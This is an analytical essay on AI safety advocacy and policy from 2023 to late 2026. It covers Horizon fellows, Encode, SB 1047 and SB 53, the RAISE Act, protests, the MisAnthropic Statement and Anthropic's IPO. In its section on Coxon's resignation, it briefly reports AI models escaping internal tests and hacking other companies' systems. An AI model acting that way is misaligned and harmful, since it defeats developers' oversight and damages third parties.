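In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that had begun as an Open Philanthropy project the year before, placed the fellows. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had one. The article made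 the fellows a possible embarrassment to their hosts, and two senators' offices stressed that the senator made the decisions.

The following month OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman and failed. Helen Toner, who resigned from the board afterwards, worked at a Georgetown think tank that got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The episode made it easier to portray people who worried about AI as reckless. But it also suggested that companies couldn't be relied on to govern themselves, which strengthened the case for legislation.

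In 2024 California's legislature took up SB 1047. Under this bill, companies building the largest AI systems would have had to test them for safety, submit to outside audits every year and be able to shut them down promptly. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, helped sponsor it. The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Its supporters then needed a bill Newsom would sign, and their next one required much less of developers.

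In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers to report safety test results to the government. Encode said it had helped shape that order, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, had advised Vice President Kamala Harris at a White House meeting in 2023. Such connections carried little influence with the new administration, so groups that wanted binding rules had to seek them from Congress and the states.

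In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for Encode. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. This showed other legislators that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favor AI safeguards. Safety advocates thus gained a rich ally, though one with commercial interests of its own.

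OpenAI also demanded documents from its critics as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). The subpoena covered all his private communications about SB 53, the California bill that had replaced SB 1047 and was still before the legislature. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether its commercial rivals were working with Encode. Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it and refused to hand over any documents.

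The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received a similar demand for documents. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A lawsuit can therefore limit what a small group can do even if the group never has to hand over the documents.

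### Two groups that kept growing

Neither Horizon nor Encode lost staff or funding during these years, as far as the available figures show.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon: fellows in a cohort | 15 (2022) | 27 (2025) |
| Horizon: employees | 2 (2022) | 11 (2023) |
| Horizon: spending | $4.2 million (2023) | $5.2 million (2024) |
| Encode: staff | 3 full-time (October 2025) | 10 (mid-2026) |
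| Encode: student network | About 1,000 students, over 50 chapters (around 2024) | Not mentioned (mid-2026) |

Horizon's staff and spending figures come from tax filings, as reported by Civic Intelligence, Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. They end in 2024, before Trump returned to office. By then Horizon had $20 million in assets, enough to run for almost four years without a new grant. Like the National Woman's Party, it had enough money to keep working for some time even if it was unpopular.

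The fellowship continued to grow. Horizon called its 2025 cohort "our largest cohort yet", according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon takes applications the summer before, so it probably chose those fellows while Biden was president, but they worked in Washington after Trump took office. Horizon says its programs together helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. In mid-2026 it was recruiting fellows for 2027, and its newer career program offered each participant up to $100,000 in funding, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

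Encode changed much more. Revanur started it as Encode Justice in 2020, at 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in the justice system. Its old website describes campaigns against surveillance in several cities and workshops for more than 20,000 students. The group also criticized the "false choice" between present harms and the possible loss of human control over AI. The digital rights group EFF counted Encode Justice's chapters as allies.

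By October 2025 the group was called Encode and had three full-time staff. According to Encode's staff page, two of its ten people in 2026 had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and another had been the lead legislative staffer for SB 53. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute had also begun funding it. Encode began outside EA, and much of the money and experience it got from the EA core came later, so it doesn't fit an account in which that core kept policy work alive by itself.

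Encode's website now describes "a small advocacy team" and does not mention chapters. If the student network no longer exists, Encode became more exclusive, in Taylor's sense, during the hostile period and lost far more participants than it gained staff. It may also have become more effective. The Knoxville citizens' group likewise needed paid staff before it could run new campaigns, but it used them to bring members back.

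The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also grew, from 20 to 28 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes plans for a larger presence in Washington. Groups that folded don't publish annual reports, so these examples can't prove that the whole policy field grew. But they make it hard to describe the period as abeyance, since the best-documented groups expanded in a hostile environment.

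### New arguments and new allies

Policy groups had to find reasons for AI safety that Republicans would accept, and national security was the most useful. Encode pursued two measures that senators could support without believing that AI might take over. It says it secured a provision in the annual defense act for 2025 that requires a positive human action by the president before any nuclear weapon is launched. The next year it obtained language in a Senate report on defense spending that directs the Pentagon's research agency to prioritize AI reliability and interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally.

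National security also gave EA and China hawks a shared interest in export controls on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for these chips. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and Banks's office didn't answer (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices*, 2025). The Senate added the measure to its version of the defense act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

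Child safety was another way into policy work. Encode worked on AI companions, the chatbots that some teenagers treat as friends, and on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish deepfake pornography of someone without consent. Trump signed the act in May 2025. It does almost nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it gave Encode allies who might support other bills and a success under a president who had just revoked Biden's order.

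These allies mattered a great deal in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Encode says it built the coalition that defeated the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so Encode can't have been decisive by itself. Many Republican governors and state officials objected to losing their powers, and child safety groups feared for laws they had already won. The coalition was still broad in September 2026, when Encode, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

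Groups with EA connections tended not to advertise them. Horizon presented itself as a source of technical expertise for the government and said its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum. By autumn 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Avoiding the EA name offered limited protection because reporters could look up a group's funders. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner ran the headline "From effective altruists to MAGA" over an article about the origins of Humans First, an AI campaign aligned with Trump's movement.

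### Openings in the states

American AI policy in 2025 illustrates what Sawyers and Meyer meant by a partly open political system. The White House had rejected the safety agenda, yet California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires outside audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

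California is especially informative because the same governor, Newsom, vetoed one bill and signed another a year later, under a much less friendly president. The second bill was weaker, and an expert report that Newsom had commissioned in the meantime recommended more transparency. Advocates who judged their chances only by the national climate would have given up before the law passed.

The groups' opportunities in the states weren't secure, though. The Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws, including California's. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would bar states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks in return. The draft was a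 threat to the policy groups, but also a sign that Congress was becoming more receptive to their concerns.

### What caution cost

AI policy groups avoided the withdrawal from politics that Sawyers and Meyer blamed for feminist losses in the 1980s, but they lowered their demands. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and Moses notes that no California law sets a standard a model must meet before release.

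Lawmakers also weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, giving up safety and liability provisions, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection. Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want it to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. An earlier protest might have embarrassed OpenAI into accepting a stronger bill, or it might have ended the negotiations.

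The weak law gave critics some way to hold OpenAI to its published safety framework, although the company had written the framework and was also interpreting it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework called for. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models that could act autonomously for long periods. It said its tests had found no such ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

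Illinois is the best evidence that California's advocates could have asked for more. Its audit requirement became law less than two years after Newsom vetoed one. But the leading AI companies are not based in Illinois, and its legislators could build on the more modest laws that California and New York had already passed. Those laws may have made the stronger Illinois law possible.

If caution lost the movement a major opportunity, it was probably in 2023, when the public had just discovered ChatGPT and the White House was friendly. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained that year that many EA institutions wouldn't fund public advocacy for a pause because they might lose influence with AI companies. In Washington, the largest donor mainly funded fellowships and think tanks, which can advise legislators but can't put much pressure on reluctant ones. Congress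 passed no general law on AI safety. Hardly anyone tried to build public pressure for one, though Congress might not have passed one even under pressure.

The National Woman's Party was far less flexible than the AI safety groups. It pursued the same amendment from 1923 until Congress passed it in 1972, and it rejected Florence Kitchelt's attempt to make the wording acceptable to labor. The supporters of SB 1047 replaced their bill within a year. Because the party persisted, the new feminists had a text ready to use. The AI groups got laws sooner but had to keep pursuing the provisions they had left out. The AI groups' approach makes more sense for people who expect serious harm within a few years.

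The party's greatest success was a single word added to someone else's civil rights bill, and Encode's nuclear provision was similarly a small addition to a defense bill that was certain to pass. Small groups can rarely get Congress to act on their own issue, so they need to know which bills are advancing and who might accept an amendment.

### The dispute over disclosure

The most serious criticism of these groups concerned Horizon. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the fellowship's ties to Open Philanthropy, EA and AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't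 work at all on issues where their funder has policy interests.

Open Philanthropy had ties to the companies Congress was considering regulating. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's favored policy, government licenses for advanced AI, would protect those companies from competition. She also thought talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing.

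One of Politico's examples involved Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organizations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows, which federal law allows. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced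 models would burden large companies and so help smaller ones.

The charge of secrecy was exaggerated, since Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first 15 fellows and said it was supporting them. But in an August 2022 document, it had also said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Horizon's page later left this out, so critics had some reason to doubt that the program had always been neutral.

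Better evidence for Zwetsloot's account comes from people who wished it weren't true. A LessWrong post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, warned AI safety supporters that many people at Horizon weren't especially worried about existential risk, and that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce it. Others told the post's writer that their experience had been different. A program meant to covertly promote one worldview in Congress would presumably have chosen fellows who shared it. This openness is a drawback for the movement, because Horizon can grow every year without adding many people who share its original funder's goals.

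Horizon's funding is still not fully transparent. Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked in 2023 how much of it came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled by Grantable show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Almost half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage money for donors they don't have to name. OpenAI has complained about a similar lack of transparency in the funding of Encode, whose website names several foundations but not its individual donors. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

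## The surge of attention and money since August 2026

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026. Over the next three months there were protests, a lawsuit to stop the most advanced AI development, and a sale of shares that may eventually produce far more money for charity than FTX promised. Before then, there had been no clear new wave of AI safety activism comparable to the revival of feminism in the 1960s.

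If AI safety's core was an abeyance structure, its members and the people it trained should hold a large share of the leading positions in the new wave, not just a few. The new activists should be making demands and using tactics that the core had preserved, and they should come to share its identity. The theory would explain the new wave poorly if most leaders came from other causes and brought methods from those causes, if most leaders wanted nothing to do with effective altruism (EA), or if people mobilized just as readily on AI issues that the core had not worked on.

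### Coxon's resignation

The alarm began in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their AI models had escaped from internal tests and hacked into other companies' systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter issue from early August, covered these escapes, nationwide protests against data centers, and an open letter calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

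On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He also called on researchers at other AI labs to reconsider their work, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

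Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and drawn much smaller audiences. Fortune (2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Sharma, an Anthropic researcher who left in February 2026. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and was far better known than Coxon, so fame can't explain the difference. The audience had probably changed, and the July escapes are the most obvious reason.

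Fortune also considers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. Both explanations could be partly right. Concern that comes from real incidents should last as long as the incidents continue, while a cascade may fade when news coverage declines.

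Critics often dismiss warnings from AI companies' staff as hype that makes the product sound powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's reply that this was "not a marketing stunt". The strongest support for his reply is that he left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company went public ten weeks later.

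Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that the heads of the leading AI companies added to the attention by calling for a slowdown themselves. After Meta's chief executive said in November that superintelligence was arriving, members of Congress again called for limits on the AI race. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes one congresswoman asking how many more of the industry's own scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted.

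### How many people took part

Far fewer people went to protests than read Coxon's posts. Nine days after he resigned, about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In October, activists held a nationwide "Freeze AI Now" protest, including a rally at OpenAI's headquarters. They wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*).

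Larger events followed in November and December. The figures for the last two events in the table come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The two counts for the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on Anthropic, come from *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

| Date | Action | Size |
|---|---|---|
| September 17 | "Stop the AI Race" rally, San Francisco | About two dozen people |
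| November 12 | Lawsuit against five AI companies | Four organizations |
| November 18 | MisAnthropic Statement | About 430 signers by the next evening, more than 1,000 by November 24 |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000 people |
| December 5 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds of people |

These numbers are small for a cause that had just reached 100 million people. New Atheism, for comparison, drew tens of thousands to its 2012 rally in Washington. The increase since September is encouraging for the organizers but doesn't establish a trend, because different groups ran the events.

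Elections may be a better sign of support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* described the November midterms as favoring candidates who back AI regulation, although the AI industry had a well-funded political committee of its own. But the Center is an advocacy group, and voters had many reasons besides AI for their choices.

### Who led the new activity

Eight organizations led the lawsuit, the statement, the PauseAI rally and the London march. Only one of them, the Center for AI Safety, belonged to the core before FTX failed. PauseAI began in 2023, and Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, came from effective altruism.

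The other six groups seem to have come mostly from outside the core. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, organized the London march with Pull The Plug UK. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former New Jersey attorney general. People from the core may have helped start or fund some of these groups, particularly those focused on AI, and a list of plaintiffs doesn't show who is paying for a case.

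*The MisAnthropic Statement* names 92 people with their positions, which allows a larger count. Its signers accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while racing to build AI that can improve itself. The table sorts the 92 people by position and, where it is well known, by earlier work.

| Group | Signers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The core: AI safety or EA organizations that existed before FTX failed | 8 | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks |
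| Possibly trained by the core: campaigners on AI risk, mostly at newer groups, and longtime AI safety researchers | 19 | Holly Elmore, Andrea Miotti, Geoffrey Irving |
| Newcomers: everyone else | 65 | Laurence Tribe, Bill McKibben, Peter Scholze |

The core therefore supplied between 9 and 29 percent of the named signers, depending on how many of the middle group it trained. It trained some of them, such as Miotti, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture before founding the campaign group ControlAI. Others in that group, such as PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, started campaigning without first working for an older organization. Even the higher figure is below the four in ten for the signers of NOW's founding statement. The two lists aren't equivalent, since NOW's signers were founding an organization and the 2026 signers only had to agree with three sentences.

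Many of the 65 newcomers may not have joined the AI safety movement. They include Guillaume Verdon, best known for arguing, as "Beff Jezos", that AI should advance faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who spent years dismissing fears of an AI takeover. A person can sign because Anthropic seems hypocritical or too powerful without believing that AI might escape human control. Among the other newcomers are about a dozen mathematicians, three of them Fields medalists, along with novelists, law professors and a former prime minister of Nepal.

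The core looks more important when one considers who organized the statement. *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter, reported that the Center had led it. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), more modestly said that it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Such modesty is useful when opponents are looking for a hidden organizer, but it also makes the core's contribution easy to underestimate.

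Coxon worked at AI companies and based his warning on what he had seen there. Whether the largest event of the autumn began inside the core therefore depends on which institutions the core includes. It began outside if the core means only EA's own organizations and funders, but inside if the core also includes the companies' safety teams, which employ many people who came through EA. Johsua found the same ambiguity in Taylor's definition. The response of Hubinger and his colleague is also relevant to the fear that AI companies had simply absorbed the safety researchers they hired. Both publicly criticized their employer's industry while working there, although neither left.

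### Old demands and borrowed tactics

The new activists took much of their program from the core. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, and PauseAI has campaigned for a longer one since that year. In 2026 Sanders, the "Freeze AI Now" protesters and the plaintiffs in California all wanted something similar. The MisAnthropic Statement also repeated a method from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety collected signatures from famous people under a single sentence about extinction.

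The lawsuit combines ideas from the movement's core with the legal skills of people outside it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which consumer lawyers know well. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about both ideas long before consumer groups did. But the plaintiffs rely on the company leaders' own warnings, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes, so the ideas reached them partly through the companies they are suing. A judge may well decide that an unfair-competition statute can't support an order as broad as a freeze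 on frontier AI.

Other tactics came from the climate movement. Giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the London march, and the marchers objected to the environmental effects of data centers as well as to unregulated AI. Phil Aroneanu, who founded Irreplaceable, earlier co-founded the climate group 350.org with Bill McKibben and others. Climate campaigners seem to be supplying opponents of AI with tactics and experienced organizers, as civil rights activists did for feminists in the 1960s.

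The Center for AI Safety, which had mainly addressed researchers and officials, also began trying to reach the public and teach newcomers. In October it started three campaigns to win over creators and the music industry, according to a press release (Center for AI Safety, 2026), and its newsletter announced a new introductory course on AI safety. Alice Paul's party never made a comparable effort to recruit newcomers.

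The comparison with abeyance is weakest on shared identity. The signers of the MisAnthropic Statement include Émile Torres, who has called EA "a dangerous cult", and several people EA donors have supported. They agreed about one company but could hardly have founded a movement together. The older advocates were also divided; the Center's newsletter reported in November that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy. In this respect, the wave looks more like New Atheism, whose members agreed on little besides their opponent.

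Opposition to data centers grew with little apparent help from the core. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centers. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July that New York's governor had ordered a one-year moratorium on those above 50 megawatts. The group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Data centers directly affect the people who live near them, which makes it easier to mobilize against them than against a possible future catastrophe. Still, the opponents' success means that public action on AI could happen without the AI safety movement.

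### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering on record. The sale created a public market for the company's shares and made earlier charitable pledges look much more valuable, though none of the money raised was itself a donation. Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

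| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | About $75 billion, if it means 5% of the whole company at $1.5 trillion | Promised |
| Co-founders' pledge | About $12 billion for each 1% of the company they own | Promised |
| Dario Amodei's donation to Public First, a political committee that supports AI safety | $1 million | Given by July |
| FTX Future Fund, for comparison | $132 million by June 2022 | Awarded before the bankruptcy |

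Anthropic's own pledge would be worth more than 500 times what the Future Fund had awarded in its first four months. If a foundation received the shares and gave away 5 percent of their value each year, it would give $3.75 billion, about twice what all the listed AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But the donors may prefer other causes. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes "could do the most good", a much broader question than how to make AI safe.

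A pledge also takes time to become a grant. Founders and employees usually agree not to sell their shares for about six months after a company goes public. If Anthropic's insiders accepted the usual terms, most can't sell before about May 2027, although some companies allow earlier sales. A founder could give shares to a foundation sooner, but the foundation might also have to wait to sell them. The protests and campaigns of autumn 2026 therefore can't have depended on this windfall.

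In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, Dina (2026) also expected money from employees and early investors, and thought Anthropic could create the largest concentration of EA-aligned wealth since FTX. The comparison is only partly fair, because FTX's wealth depended on a fraud and its bankruptcy estate could demand gifts back. Anthropic's shares trade on a public market, and many shareholders will decide separately what to do with theirs, so the arrest of one person could not stop the giving.

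But the new donors all hold Anthropic stock, so their giving depends on its price. The field's older donors don't provide much protection, because Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. A fall in the price could reduce giving from both groups at once.

Anthropic's shareholders would also probably lose money if some of their possible grantees succeeded, because a pause in frontier development or a victory for the plaintiffs in California would reduce the value of the shares that pay for the grants. This conflict was weaker with FTX's money, because FTX's main business was cryptocurrency. Even donors who are sincere about safety may find it easier to fund research that helps Anthropic than campaigns that would stop it. Personal ties also make independence harder. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, works at Anthropic and is married to its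 president, Daniela Amodei, according to eNCA.

The MisAnthropic Statement is some evidence that the core was still willing to criticize Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organized it the day before the share sale, when embarrassment would hurt the company most. A harder test will be whether organizations are as willing to criticize Anthropic after accepting its founders' money, which has not yet arrived.

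### Attacks on effective altruism

Hostility toward EA rose along with attention to AI. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to efforts by some of them to reduce suffering on shrimp farms. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, said groups with ties to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

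Conservative websites began describing the protests as artificial within two weeks of Coxon's resignation. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, asked who was behind the alarm, and Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue.

Sacks's accusation resembles an unfriendly version of the abeyance claim, since both attribute the new activity to a small, well-funded network. The accusation is partly right, because the Center for AI Safety organized the statement and the campaigns for creators, and EA donors have paid for a large part of the field. But a conspiracy of EA donors would not have needed Public Citizen or Extinction Rebellion, and if the network was manufacturing protest in September, its spending produced very little in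 San Francisco.

Critics on the other side say EA is too close to the AI companies. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that promises of future charity don't excuse reckless greed now. Scharpf, an economist, also points out that development economists were measuring the cost-effectiveness of aid programs years before EA existed. Shortly before this criticism appeared, Anthropic happened to go public on the same day that Netflix released *The Altruists*, a series about Bankman-Fried's fraud.

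Conservatives accuse EA of holding the AI industry back, while Torres and Scharpf think it helps the industry's owners look virtuous. The second accusation is more dangerous for the core because it could separate EA from the people now protesting against AI. Almost nobody who joins these protests will want to defend a movement they associate with Anthropic's billionaires.

EA's leaders have mostly treated the attention as an opportunity. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended its New York conference, thought that without EA's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously even today. That is probably too generous, since many people outside EA were warning about AI by 2023, but without EA the field would plausibly have had fewer specialists and less developed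 proposals.

### Whether conditions improved

By the autumn, conditions for AI policy had improved in some places. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the federal government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June and lifted the restrictions by early July. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October. So an administration that opposed most regulation was willing to act in particular cases, as Sawyers and Meyer would expect of a partly open political system. But in August the White House had decided not to publish its AI framework, and the attacks on EA were harsher than anything the administration had directed at it in 2025.

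The order of events suggests that alarming news mobilized people more than a friendlier climate did. The models escaped in July, attention surged in September, and the worst attacks on EA followed. In Taylor's theory, hostility usually has to ease before a movement can mobilize widely again. In 2026 the hostility grew partly because the movement was mobilizing. The people who marched in London had less reason to care about this hostility, since few of them had any connection to EA.
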